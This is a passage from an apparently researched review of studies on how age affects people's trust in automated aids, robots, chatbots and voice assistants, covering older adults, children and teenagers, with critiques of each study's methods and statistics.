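In this experiment, working memory correlated modestly with accuracy among younger adults in some conditions and not at all among older adults, the reverse of what Leidheiser found. The two experiments used similar tasks but gave conflicting results about whose performance depends on working memory, and neither links it to older people's failure to catch errors.

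But these experiments do not show that older people catch errors as well as younger people in all circumstances. Leidheiser gave younger adults 10 seconds for each decision and older adults 20. The older group took 10.2 seconds on average, so the younger group's limit would have been too short for a typical decision. Textor gave younger and older adults 13 and 20 seconds respectively, and the older adults also did worse on the second task, perhaps because they put more effort into the taxis. Older people may have matched younger people's accuracy by spending longer on each decision and neglecting the radio. That is sensible when sorting pills at home but may be impossible when driving.

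Textor also planned the sample to detect large effects, so a moderate age difference could have escaped notice.

In both map tasks, the map on the screen contained what a person needed to check the aid. To check a dose, people have to remember the prescription for weeks or look it up, and a test of remembering letters for a few seconds doesn't measure that kind of memory. The results therefore count against working memory as a general cause of complacency, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation, that people miss errors when they have forgotten the right answer. This would also explain why older adults did worse in the medication task than in the map tasks, though the medication task differs from them in many other ways.

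Ho and colleagues argue that if older people do accept wrong advice even from poor care systems, greater reliability should help them, even if it makes them somewhat complacent. Suppose a medication reminder is right for 67.5% of doses and its user catches 60% of the errors. Over 100 doses, 13 errors get through. If a better reminder is right for 99% of doses and its user catches no errors, only one gets through. The 60% is invented, but the user of the poor reminder would have to catch about 97% of its errors to do as well. Complacency is still a danger if the rare error is much more serious than the common ones.

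### Does trust fall after a failure?

People who notice an error also have to decide how much to trust the next piece of advice. Two studies of self-driving cars tested whether older people lower their trust less than younger people do after a failure.

*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a survey of 86 younger adults (average age 28) and 52 older adults (average age 71.5). Each read eight short stories about a person in a self-driving car and rated how much they would trust the car, from 1 to 7. The car arrived without trouble in some stories and failed in others, for example by driving through a road closure marked only by a small cone.

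The two age groups gave similar ratings overall, and both trusted the car more when it worked, but younger adults lowered their trust more after failures. If age made no difference, a gap in adjustment this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the age groups did not differ significantly on the failure stories alone or the success stories alone. The younger adults also came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, and scored higher on a test of computer proficiency, so familiarity with technology might explain part of the result.

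In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 19 younger and 17 older participants videos of an automated car in a car park and had them imagine crossing an empty parking space. A steady light on the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would let the pedestrian cross. The lights matched the car's movements in the first 18 trials but were wrong in six of the next 18. In three of those six, the car began to turn into the space while showing only the steady light.

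Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.8 to 5.3 after the correct signals and fell to 4.0 after the faulty ones. Older participants trusted the signals more across the whole experiment (5.2 versus 4.3), but the age groups did not differ significantly in how their trust changed. Older participants also found the signals more useful overall, but not significantly more satisfying. Younger participants' ratings of both usefulness and satisfaction fell further after the malfunctions. Feelings of safety fell similarly in both groups.

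The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. With only 36 participants, Hensch and colleagues could easily have missed a difference in trust like the one in the survey, and the changes in their usefulness and satisfaction ratings are consistent with such a difference. Their study also tested calibration better, because six failures in 18 trials are much stronger evidence about a system than one failure in a story.

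A smaller fall in ratings doesn't prove that someone missed the error. Hensch and colleagues suggest that light signals could compensate for older pedestrians' weaker sight and slower reactions. People who gain more from a working signal might reasonably still find it useful when it is right two times in three, if they also watch the car. Participants pressed a key when they would no longer cross, but the analysis covers their ratings rather than those decisions, so it can't show whether older people would have stepped in front of the car.

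*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* recommends that cars give older drivers a longer warning before a possible failure, because older people lowered their trust less than younger people did. A better reason for this advice is that older adults in the map and taxi experiments caught the aid's errors as often as younger adults did but needed more time.

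## How do children and teenagers decide whether to trust a machine?

Children as young as three are less willing to learn from a machine after hearing it make an obvious mistake. In one experiment, six- and seven-year-olds lost trust faster than adults. Children and teenagers are much worse at judging whether to trust a machine when its mistakes are hard to spot, as a chatbot's usually are.

### Wrong names for familiar things

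Most research on young children's trust uses the selective-trust method. An informant (a person, robot or voice assistant) names objects the child already knows. Some children hear the right names and others hear wrong ones, such as "shoe" for a ball. The informant then gives a made-up name to an object the child has never seen. The child can't check this name, so accepting it is a sign of trust. If children accept more new names from informants that got the familiar ones right, they are basing their trust on past accuracy.

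In another version, two informants give different names for the same new object, and the child picks one. Even a child who trusts both informants or neither has to show a preference.

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore, each with a single informant. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. The older children also trusted an inaccurate robot about as much as an inaccurate adult, but the younger ones trusted the inaccurate robot less.

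In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) studied 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. Each child heard from an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children's trust in voice assistants and robots depended on past accuracy, but they generally trusted people even after hearing them make mistakes.

In both experiments, the youngest children were more lenient towards people than towards machines. A conference abstract by Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, fits this pattern. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot.

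By contrast, PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which children chose a robot more often than a person when both had been reliable, though the preference for people grew with age. This may not contradict the other findings, because when neither informant has made a mistake, the choice shows which one a child likes better rather than how readily the child forgives errors.

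Older children can also use a description of machines' abilities to decide which one to trust. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025, *The Minds That Matter*) showed children aged six to nine pictures of robots that differed only in colour. An experimenter said that one could understand and remember things (the "Mind" robot), another could feel happy, sad or loving (the "Heart" robot), and a third could feel hunger and pain (the "Body" robot). Forty-eight children then heard pairs of the robots give conflicting names for new objects. From about seven and a half, children chose the Mind robot over the Heart robot more often than chance. When 48 other children chose which robot's sharing to imitate, they showed no clear preference between the Mind and Heart robots at any age.

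Selective trust can begin before seven and a half, since even three-year-olds can react to a mistake they have heard. These robots had made no mistakes, so children had to work out for themselves that understanding matters more than kindness for naming things. The descriptions also didn't say what each robot couldn't do, so a six-year-old may have assumed that the loving robot was clever too. But this ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole age trend, because in a separate study that spelled out the limits, children rated the Mind robot as smarter than the Heart robot only from about seven.

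### Losing trust faster than adults

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (2024), Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues tested 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults on the same online game. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names. A partner, either a small humanoid robot or a young woman on video, guessed first. The player then chose a name and learned whether each guess was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

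In the first round, about 61% of children and 81% of adults followed the partner, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Most players in both groups still followed the partner after the first mistake, but by the last round this had fallen to 11% to 25% of children, depending on the version of the game, and 32% to 46% of adults.

To compare age groups, Flanagan and colleagues measured how much less often each player followed the partner after its first mistake than before it. The average drop was 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and 33 among adults. Four- and five-year-olds were in between and did not differ significantly from either group. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference between the older children and the adults was fairly small (0.31 standard deviations).

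The paper's title is slightly misleading, because the older children were also more sceptical of an inaccurate human. Whether the partner was a robot or a person made no overall difference at any age. The clearest exception was that six- and seven-year-olds were more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a woman who did, but each version of the game had only 28 children across all ages, so this finding needs to be replicated.

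The children may not have been better calibrated than the adults. A player who abandons the partner has to pick between two other names, so following gives better odds whenever the partner's chance of being right is above one in three. Before the last round, the partner had been right four times out of seven. A player going by that record would have kept following unless they suspected that the partner had changed. Adults may have more experience with sources that are sometimes wrong, which is roughly how Flanagan and colleagues explain the result.

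That defence is weaker when the partner was deliberately unhelpful. In one version, the partner laughed after each of its mistakes and said it had told the player the wrong answer. After the woman did this twice, only 2 of 28 children followed her next guess, compared with 15 of 28 adults. The adults did recognise her bad intentions when asked. But they were playing alone for payment, while an experimenter guided the children over a video call, so some of the adults may have cared less about winning.

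### Giving in to three robots

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite age difference. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s test of peer pressure. Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a target line, which is easy to do alone. The others at the table answered first, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer.

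Sixty adults took the test alone, with three people secretly working for the researchers, or with three small humanoid robots. On the 12 trials where the group gave wrong answers, the human group made adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. Of 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 took the test alone and 22 took it with the robots. The children with the robots did worse on those 12 trials but not on the six where the robots were right, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

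On those 12 trials, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. This doesn't mean that 74% of the children conformed. There were two wrong lines to choose from, so some ordinary mistakes would have matched the robots by chance. If ordinary mistakes were split evenly between the two lines, roughly half of all the wrong answers reflected the robots' influence.

Children in the word game needed information they didn't have, but children in the line test could see the answer for themselves. A child who agreed with the robots in the line test may have known that the robots were wrong, so the test measures willingness to disagree in public more than trust.

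Several other differences could have made the robots more influential. There were three of them, they were physically present, and they sometimes looked at the child after answering. The experimenter introduced them by name and treated them much like participants, so some children may have been deferring to the adult. Nobody told the children which answers were right, whereas the word game exposed every mistake immediately. The children were also slightly older than those in the word game, though the word game provided no evidence that children become more compliant with age.

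Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with a group of human peers, so they could not compare the robots' influence with that of other children. A useful follow-up would have children write their answers privately, which reduced conformity among Asch's adults. If the robots' influence disappeared, the children had probably been avoiding disagreement, but if it remained, they may have believed the robots.

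A child using a chatbot at home is in neither situation. The child usually deals with only one chatbot and has no audience, which should make disagreeing easier. But no buzzer or similar signal alerts the child when an answer is wrong.

### What teenagers say about AI

Much of the evidence on teenagers comes from questionnaires, which are a weak guide to behaviour. Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues surveyed 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy for *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 32% of the adolescents and 17% of the parents often used AI for school or work. About 22% of adolescents and 12% of parents at least sometimes asked it how to behave in particular situations. Adolescents were also more likely to think AI often gives better advice than their family (15% versus 4%).

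Piombo and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that adolescents also trusted the accuracy of AI's information more than parents did. About 52% of adolescents and 63% of parents said they believed the information at least sometimes. Nearly identical figures appear for a separate question about whether AI does some tasks better than humans, so one set may be a copying error. The survey is reasonable evidence that these teenagers used AI more than the parents did, but not that they believed its information more readily.

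Adolescents whose parents were more authoritarian tended to ask AI for behavioural advice more often (a correlation of 0.34). Authoritarian parenting may lead teenagers to consult AI, or some other feature of these families may explain both the parenting and the AI use.

How much teenagers say they trust AI differs between places, with no clear link to whether they check its answers. In *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, trust in AI's output was low, yet most participants did not regularly check it. Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) gave chatbots fairly high trust ratings, though some of those interviewed had seen them invent references or distort literary and historical facts. Many blamed how they had asked the question and reworded it. After repeated failures, they tended to ask fewer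 questions of that kind but did not lose trust in the chatbot generally.

Students who avoid using a chatbot only for the topics it gets wrong are calibrating their trust well, in the way Lee and See call specificity. Rewording the question is riskier, because a student who keeps trying until the answer looks right may end up with a more convincing mistake.

Teenagers may also mean different things by "trustworthy". In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers built working chatbots and adjusted how the chatbots talked. When a student's instructions were unclear, the software secretly replaced some replies with fluent but false ones, so that students would meet errors while testing. Students could set the chatbot's confidence (how definitely it stated answers) and transparency (how openly it explained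 its limits) from 1 to 3.

| Chatbots built by | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school students | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school students (10–13) | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school students (14–18) | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The younger students apparently wanted a trustworthy chatbot to sound confident, while high school students cared more about it admitting its limits. But the three groups attended different courses, and high school students built only 17 of the 119 chatbots. The settings also show what students wanted from a chatbot, which may have little to do with how well they catch its errors.

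Middle school students built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were supposed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called two chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including one designed to be wrong, because both did what they were meant to do. Someone who uses the word this way could give a high trust rating to a chatbot whose answers they would never believe. Another student understood that a chatbot can sound confident while giving a false answer. That student set confidence to high for a deliberately wrong chatbot but to medium for a schoolwork chatbot, so that the schoolwork chatbot would accept correction.

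### Mistakes that are hard to see

Any child in a selective-trust experiment can tell that a ball isn't a shoe, so these experiments are good for studying what children do after noticing a mistake. They provide little evidence about whether children would notice one on an unfamiliar subject.

Children's trust in a robot seems to depend partly on the subject. Mao (2025), in *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots*, gave 107 Chinese children aged four to six conflicting information from a robot and a person. The children preferred whichever informant was accurate, particularly for the names of objects. They were less consistent on physical science, where they tended to pick the robot even when it had been inaccurate, but to accept what the person said.

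Young children may also accept an answer that explains nothing. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six to choose between a familiar voice assistant and either another child or a teacher. One of the two gave real explanations, such as that fish take in oxygen through their gills, while the other gave circular ones, such as that fish breathe under water and don't live on land.

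Children generally preferred to ask the voice assistant and preferred its answers. They usually rated its explanations as good even when these were circular, while their ratings of a teacher who gave circular explanations were evenly split. Still, they chose the assistant over the teacher more often when it gave real explanations rather than circular ones. Six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

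The experiment probably exaggerates children's trust in voice assistants. Each child chose the assistant they knew best, but the teacher was a stranger in a picture, and an experimenter read out all the answers. Children also said whose answer they liked, which isn't quite the same as whose they believed. The circular explanations were true but useless, so accepting them is a less serious mistake than accepting a falsehood.

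Reading experiments show more clearly how children come to use factual errors when judging a source. Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, describe an earlier experiment by Einav and colleagues in which children aged eight to ten read pairs of webpages, with errors on one page in each pair. When the children later answered new questions, they favoured the accurate page only if the other page had typing errors. Factual errors and exaggerations didn't put them off, even when they could identify the faulty page.

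Brown and Gummerum ran a similar test with 153 adolescents aged 11 to 16 and 222 aged 16 to 20, using webpages about octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. Each faulty page contained four errors, either of typing or of meaning. Participants answered four questions whose answers differed between the accurate and faulty pages, so someone choosing between the pages at random would take an average of two answers from the accurate one.

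Only the older group took answers from the accurate page more often than chance, and only when the faulty page's errors were in meaning. They took an average of 2.36 answers from the accurate page, or 2.58 if they had first practised telling real headlines from fake ones, but the difference was not significant. Even with practice, they took more than a third of their answers from the faulty page.

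When asked directly to find the four errors of meaning, the older group found about 1.2 on average and the younger group about 1.0. Noticing more errors may therefore explain only part of the older group's advantage. Many of the older participants were also university students, and the younger group read simpler versions of the pages, so the difference may not be due to age alone. Across both groups, more than 60% of participants did not mention accuracy when explaining how they chose a page, and many mentioned its appearance.

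These were webpages, and chatbots may be harder to judge because their writing rarely contains the typing errors that put off the eight- to ten-year-olds. Early results from a student project at the University of Michigan, *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, suggest that children get better between the ages of 7 and 14 at spotting which informant made a grammatical error, but that skill is little help against a false statement in perfect grammar. Middle school students in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) got better with practice at identifying AI agents posing as classmates, but a student who knows that an answer came from a chatbot may still not know that it is wrong.

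Older students report much the same difficulty. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), they said they caught invented references and wrong facts in familiar subjects but tended to miss subtler flaws in reasoning in unfamiliar ones. Such reports can't measure how often students are fooled, because students can't report errors they never noticed.

Young children in the experiments stopped trusting a machine that had clearly been wrong. Children can respond to a chatbot the same way, but its mistakes may be harder to notice. A child who rejects a robot for calling a ball a shoe may still accept a chatbot's fluent but false account of how antibiotics work, and will have no reason to distrust its next answer unless someone points out the mistake.

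## Do the same age differences appear with chatbots and humanlike assistants?

Findings differ on which age group trusts chatbots and voice assistants most. In a large American experiment, the youngest adults were the most sceptical, but in a Polish survey, older people trusted AI less than younger people did. In earlier research reviewed by Cohn and colleagues, people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did, but Generation Z trusted a customer service chatbot less than Millennials did. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the questions researchers asked and the people they studied.

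### Rating answers that were all correct

In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, 1,485 Americans each clicked through 20 prewritten questions about cooking, careers, travel, illnesses and medications, such as whether someone who takes Tylenol should also take Topamax. A simulated chatbot answered in text, and about half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and risk and said whether they would check it against another source. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and how humanlike the system was.

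The table shows each generation's odds of choosing a higher rating, relative to the average of the four generations. A value of 1 means no difference from that average.

| Generation | Trustworthiness of the system | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (18–26) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Millennials (27–42) | No significant difference | 1.38 |
| Gen X (43–57) | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Baby Boomers (58–77) | No significant difference | 0.80 |

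Gen X's odds of giving a higher trustworthiness rating were almost twice those of Gen Z. The youngest and oldest groups were about equally sceptical about accuracy, and the two groups in between were more positive. Comparing only the youngest and oldest groups, as much of the earlier research did, would have shown almost no difference in perceived accuracy.

Generation predicted ratings of trustworthiness and human likeness slightly better than age in years did, by about 3 points on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. For accuracy ratings the difference was 20 points, which is strong evidence that generation is the better predictor. But this may only be because accuracy ratings rise and then fall with age, a pattern the models using age in years couldn't fit because they allowed only a steady rise or a steady fall.

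The generations also differed in gender and race. About 71% of the Gen Z participants were women and half were white, compared with 54% and 90% of the Baby Boomers. Gen Z's lower trustworthiness ratings and Gen X's higher ones remained after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender. Ratings of the system's competence rose with age, but that trend was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

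On a human-likeness scale that ran up to 25, Gen Z scored the system about 1.1 points below average and Baby Boomers scored it about 0.5 points above. Baby Boomers also found its answers less accurate than average, so people can treat a chatbot as humanlike without believing it more.

Adding a voice made participants of all ages rate the answers as more accurate, raising their odds of giving a higher rating by about 25% compared with text alone. The voice only read out the words on the screen, so it gave no new reason to believe them. In signal detection terms, the higher ratings look like a change in bias, and the voice might make false answers more believable too. Starting answers with "Here's what I found" rather than "Here's what the system found" made no difference, perhaps because participants stopped noticing a phrase they had seen 20 times.

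Older participants were no more or less willing to check answers overall, but they differed from younger participants on particular topics. With each additional 17 years or so of age, the odds of being more willing to check rose by 40% for medications and 15% for illnesses, but fell by 24% for cooking, 11% for travel and 9% for careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people have more illnesses and take more medicines, so a mistake on those subjects could do them more harm. Participants only stated their intentions and did not have to look anything up.

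### Telling good medical advice from bad

As far as Cohn and colleagues could tell, every answer in their experiment was accurate, so the most sceptical participants judged accuracy worst. Their scepticism might have helped them if some answers had been wrong.

In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Switzerland and the UK, 15 exchanges in which a chatbot gave advice about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child's high fever. The researchers, rather than a clinician, judged the advice accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five.

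Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about 2 points less than the accurate advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. Age made no significant difference. Participants gave their age in five bands, and trust fell by an estimated 0.06 points from each band to the next older one. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, people aged 55 and over might have trusted the advice up to 0.7 points less than 18- to 24-year-olds, or up to 0.2 points more. So a steady age trend as large as the effect of accuracy is unlikely. But only 19 participants were 55 or older, so the experiment provides little evidence about people in their seventies.

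On average, 75% of participants agreed that a piece of accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of inaccurate advice. Those rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4, so participants could tell good advice from bad but made many mistakes. They did worse with some of the more dangerous symptoms. Only 11% accepted inaccurate advice about heartburn, but 27% accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain and 36% about a headache with disturbed vision.

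Denecke and Gabarron did not test whether age affected the gap between trust in accurate and inaccurate advice. If younger participants had told the two apart well and older ones had given both a middling trust score, average trust would have been the same at every age, even though the older group was much easier to mislead.

### Asking about AI in general

Many older people say they distrust AI when pollsters ask about it without showing any of its answers. In the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, which surveyed 3,379 Americans aged 50 and over in early 2024, 74% said they would have very little or no trust in health information generated by AI, and 1% would find it very trustworthy.

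In the questionnaire for the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Health Literacy* (2024), respondents rated pharmacists, websites and other sources only if they had used them in the past year, but everyone had to say how much they "would" trust AI. Among people who had consulted a pharmacist, 71% found the information very trustworthy. Comparing that with the 1% for AI is unfair to AI, because many of those rating it had presumably never asked it about their health.

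A year later, the National Poll on Healthy Aging asked 2,883 people aged 50 and over about AI-generated information of all kinds, and only 46% had very little or no trust in it. The 28-point difference from the year before doesn't show that distrust fell by that much, because the question had widened from health information and the possible answers had changed from degrees of trustworthiness to "a lot", "some", "very little" and "not at all".

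In the 2025 poll, 70% of people who had used AI had at least some trust in its information, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Using AI may make people trust it more, or people who already trust it may be more willing to try it. Users were also more confident that they could spot incorrect information from AI (57% compared with 41%), but nobody tested whether they could.

Both polls left out people under 50, so they can't show that older people trust AI less than younger people do. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults and found a strong negative association between age and trust in AI.

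Wójcik and colleagues recruited an unusual sample, mainly through Instagram and beginning with an account about AI. Of their respondents, 84% had used AI for health matters. In the 2025 Michigan poll, only 14% had used it to get health information. Recruiting through Instagram could have distorted the age difference in either direction. Older Instagram users are probably keener on technology than others their age, which would make the difference look smaller. But it would look larger if the younger respondents came mostly from the AI account and the older ones from accounts about cooking or family life. The researchers couldn't check which account each respondent came from, because all the accounts shared the same survey link.

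### Why someone can distrust AI and believe its answers

Nearly all of these results could describe the same 70-year-old woman without contradiction. She might tell a pollster that she wouldn't trust AI about her health, then read a clear answer about her medication, rate it as mostly accurate, and say that she would still ask her pharmacist. In the poll, she can judge AI only by its reputation, but in the experiment she can also judge the answer. This may be why age mattered so little in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, where participants had specific advice to assess.

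This can't be the whole explanation, since Cohn and colleagues' participants also saw answers and the generations still differed. Their sample probably also lacked many of the most distrustful older people, because everyone in it had used voice technology before. In the 2025 Michigan poll, 46% of all respondents had very little or no trust, compared with 30% of those who had used AI. Nearly all young adults have used such technology, so excluding non-users removes more older people than younger ones and makes the older group look more trusting than it is.

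Experience with AI may also affect trust differently at different ages. Cohn and colleagues suggest that Gen Z is wary because it has seen more of AI's mistakes, though they could not test this. In the Michigan poll, older people who had used AI trusted it more. Both could be true if a few successful uses ease a vague suspicion and long use reveals errors. Testing this would require following the same people from their first use of a chatbot, but participants in these studies answered questions only once.

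### A doctor's picture and a synthetic voice

An assistant's appearance can change which age group trusts it more. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) had 45 students and 45 older adults (average age 73), none of whom had diabetes, answer 30 questions about managing the disease. A third of each age group worked alone, and the rest used a smartphone app that suggested an answer to each question and was wrong ten times. The app showed some users a picture of gears and others a picture of a smiling female doctor.

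Participants could agree with a suggestion or reject it and choose another answer. They could look at the other options before deciding, with a 30-second penalty. Pak and colleagues scored dependence from 1 (rejecting a suggestion outright) to 4 (agreeing without looking at the other options).

| Age group and picture | Trust (1–7) | Dependence (1–4) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, gears | 4.5 | 3.0 | 62% |
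| Students, doctor | 5.4 | 3.3 | 65% |
| Older adults, gears | 5.2 | 3.1 | 63% |
| Older adults, doctor | 5.1 | 3.3 | 66% |

The doctor's picture raised trust only among the students but raised dependence in both groups. The older adults seemed to trust the app more than the students did with the gears, while the students trusted it slightly more with the doctor. Each version of the app had about 15 people from each age group, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

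Following the app was sensible. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 67%, while students who worked alone got 49% of the questions right and older adults who worked alone got 54%. That 67% is also slightly higher than the average in any group. The people who saw the doctor came close to it, perhaps by doing little more than accepting the suggestions.

Pak and colleagues had expected the picture to affect older people more. They speculated that a doctor in her mid-twenties might have seemed too unlike the older participants, or might have reminded them of stereotypes about old age.

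In 2014, Pak, McLaughlin and Bass asked 60 students and 47 older adults (average age 73) to rate their trust in diabetes apps that showed a younger or older male or female doctor. An on-screen note gave the app's past accuracy as 45%, 70% or 95%, but its advice in the experiment was always correct. The full experiment appears in Pak (2015), *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance*.

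The older participants' trust did not depend significantly on the doctor's apparent age. The students preferred older-looking doctors, but only for apps that had been right 45% of the time. Participants overall trusted the young woman less than the young man at 45% reliability, and the older woman less than the older man at 70%. These results suggest that people rely on stereotypes when an app's record is poor or mediocre.

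Older participants' trust ratings were modestly higher than students', by about 0.35 points on a 7-point scale, after adjustment for knowledge of diabetes. Trust rose by 0.7 to 1.1 points with each step up in stated reliability, depending on which doctor the app showed. Only 6% of the variation in ratings was between people. The rest was among each person's own ratings, and some of it was random. Age would therefore have been little help in predicting how much someone trusted a particular app.

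Goodman's 2024 experiment, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, tested voices without faces. In it, 77 students (average age 19) and 73 older adults (average age 70) read descriptions of patients' symptoms. A synthetic voice then named a diagnosis and recommended emergency care, an appointment or self-care. Both age groups rated their trust in the voices at about 3.2 out of 5. But the older adults said they were more likely to follow the recommendation themselves, averaging 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.4 for the students, a large difference (0.84 standard deviations).

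Some of that difference may reflect attitudes to medical care rather than to machines. The gap between the age groups was about 1 point when the voice recommended emergency care but 0.4 points when it recommended self-care. Someone who follows a machine's advice to see a doctor will have the diagnosis checked by a person, so this kind of reliance is fairly safe. The older adults were noticeably less willing to follow advice to treat themselves at home, where nobody would catch a mistake. This is consistent with Cohn and colleagues' experiment, in which older adults were more willing to check answers about health.

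Goodman's results also count against a simple explanation based on experience. The older adults used voice assistants more often than the students did, and frequency of use had almost no correlation with trust (0.02). But the older group may have been unusual, because a market research company recruited its members and paid them $50 each, while the students took part for course credit.

Differences in the voices' apparent age and gender explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. Participants trusted a voice more when they felt similar to it, but sharing its age and gender did not reliably predict trust. Older adults trusted all four voices about equally. Neither this experiment nor the one with the pictured doctors supports matching an assistant's apparent age to its user's. The test of older voices was weak, though, because participants guessed that the two "older" speakers were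 about 43 and 39.

### Which studies measured calibration?

Most of these studies can show how much people trust an assistant but not whether they trust it at the right times.

| Study | Did participants see wrong advice? | What researchers measured | Evidence on calibration by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | No | Trust, perceived accuracy, intention to check | None |
| National Poll on Healthy Aging, 2024 and 2025 | They saw no advice | Trust | None |
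| Wójcik and colleagues | They saw no advice | Trust, reported use | None |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Yes, 5 of 15 answers | Trust, perceived accuracy, intentions | None, though they measured it for all ages together |
| Pak and colleagues, gears or doctor | Yes, 10 of 30 suggestions | Trust, dependence, correct answers | Indirect, from the share of correct answers |
| Pak and colleagues, doctor's age and gender | No, but stated reliability varied | Trust | Partial, from how trust followed stated reliability |
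| Goodman | Not compared with right advice | Trust, intention to follow | None |

Only the experiment with the gears and the doctor recorded what people did with advice that was sometimes wrong. But Pak and colleagues averaged dependence over right and wrong suggestions, so the two age groups could have had similar scores even if one caught many more errors. A participant who accepted all 30 suggestions would have answered 20 questions correctly. Another might have accepted 18 of the 20 right suggestions, rejected four of the ten wrong ones, and then found the correct answer to two of those four. That person would also have scored 20, despite spotting four errors.

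## Does age affect how easily people are persuaded or defrauded with AI?

In a Japanese experiment, older adults were somewhat more likely than students to change their answer to a moral dilemma after reading ChatGPT's objections. In an American experiment, older adults were better than the youngest participants at distrusting an AI's wrong answers. American fraud reports suggest that people over 60 lose money less often than younger adults but lose more when they do.

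These results can all be true because they concern different outcomes. A person who changes their mind may have heard a good argument, while believing a false explanation is a mistake that may be harmless. How much people lose to fraud also depends on how often criminals contact them and how much money they have.

### Arguing with ChatGPT about a trolley

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 students (average age 21) and 74 older adults (average age 74). Participants considered two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, they could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, they could stop it only by pushing a man to his death. They rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate the sacrifice was, and said how confident they were and how difficult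 the decision was.

An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, which the participant read aloud. Afterwards, participants rated the sacrifice again. The table shows how many crossed to the other side of the scale.

| Dilemma | Students | Older adults | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
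| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The evidence on reversals is weak, because a gap this large across the two dilemmas would occur by chance about 8% of the time if age made no difference. There is slightly stronger evidence that age affected how far people moved along the scale. Older adults' ratings shifted significantly more than students' in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

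The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Tamura and colleagues calculated that it could reliably detect only a large difference, such as one between 50% and 78%. They did not register their analysis in advance and describe their tests as exploratory.

Older adults were more confident in their first answers than students were, which makes their readiness to change them more surprising. In the switch dilemma, confident people were less likely to reverse, yet older adults' odds of reversing were about 2.1 times the students' before any adjustment. After adjusting for confidence, IQ, trust in AI and experience of chatbots, they were 4.6 times the students', with a plausible range of 1.4 to 15.

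The adjustment for experience is especially suspect. About 84% of the students but only 12% of the older adults had used a system like ChatGPT before, so separating age from experience depends heavily on the nine students who had never used one and the nine older adults who had. Older participants may have been responding to the novelty of hearing arguments from a machine.

The older adults may also have found these arguments more convincing. Most participants approved of diverting the trolley in the switch dilemma, so most of the objections appealed to the wrongness of killing. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults gave more weight to that concern than younger adults did. If so, an argument for cold calculation might have moved the students more.

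Tamura and colleagues suggest that older adults with fewer mental resources rely on the machine's reasoning to save effort. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgment scored lower than those who didn't on nine of ten intelligence subtests. Across both age groups, a person with an IQ 15 points lower had about 2.5 times the odds of reversing.

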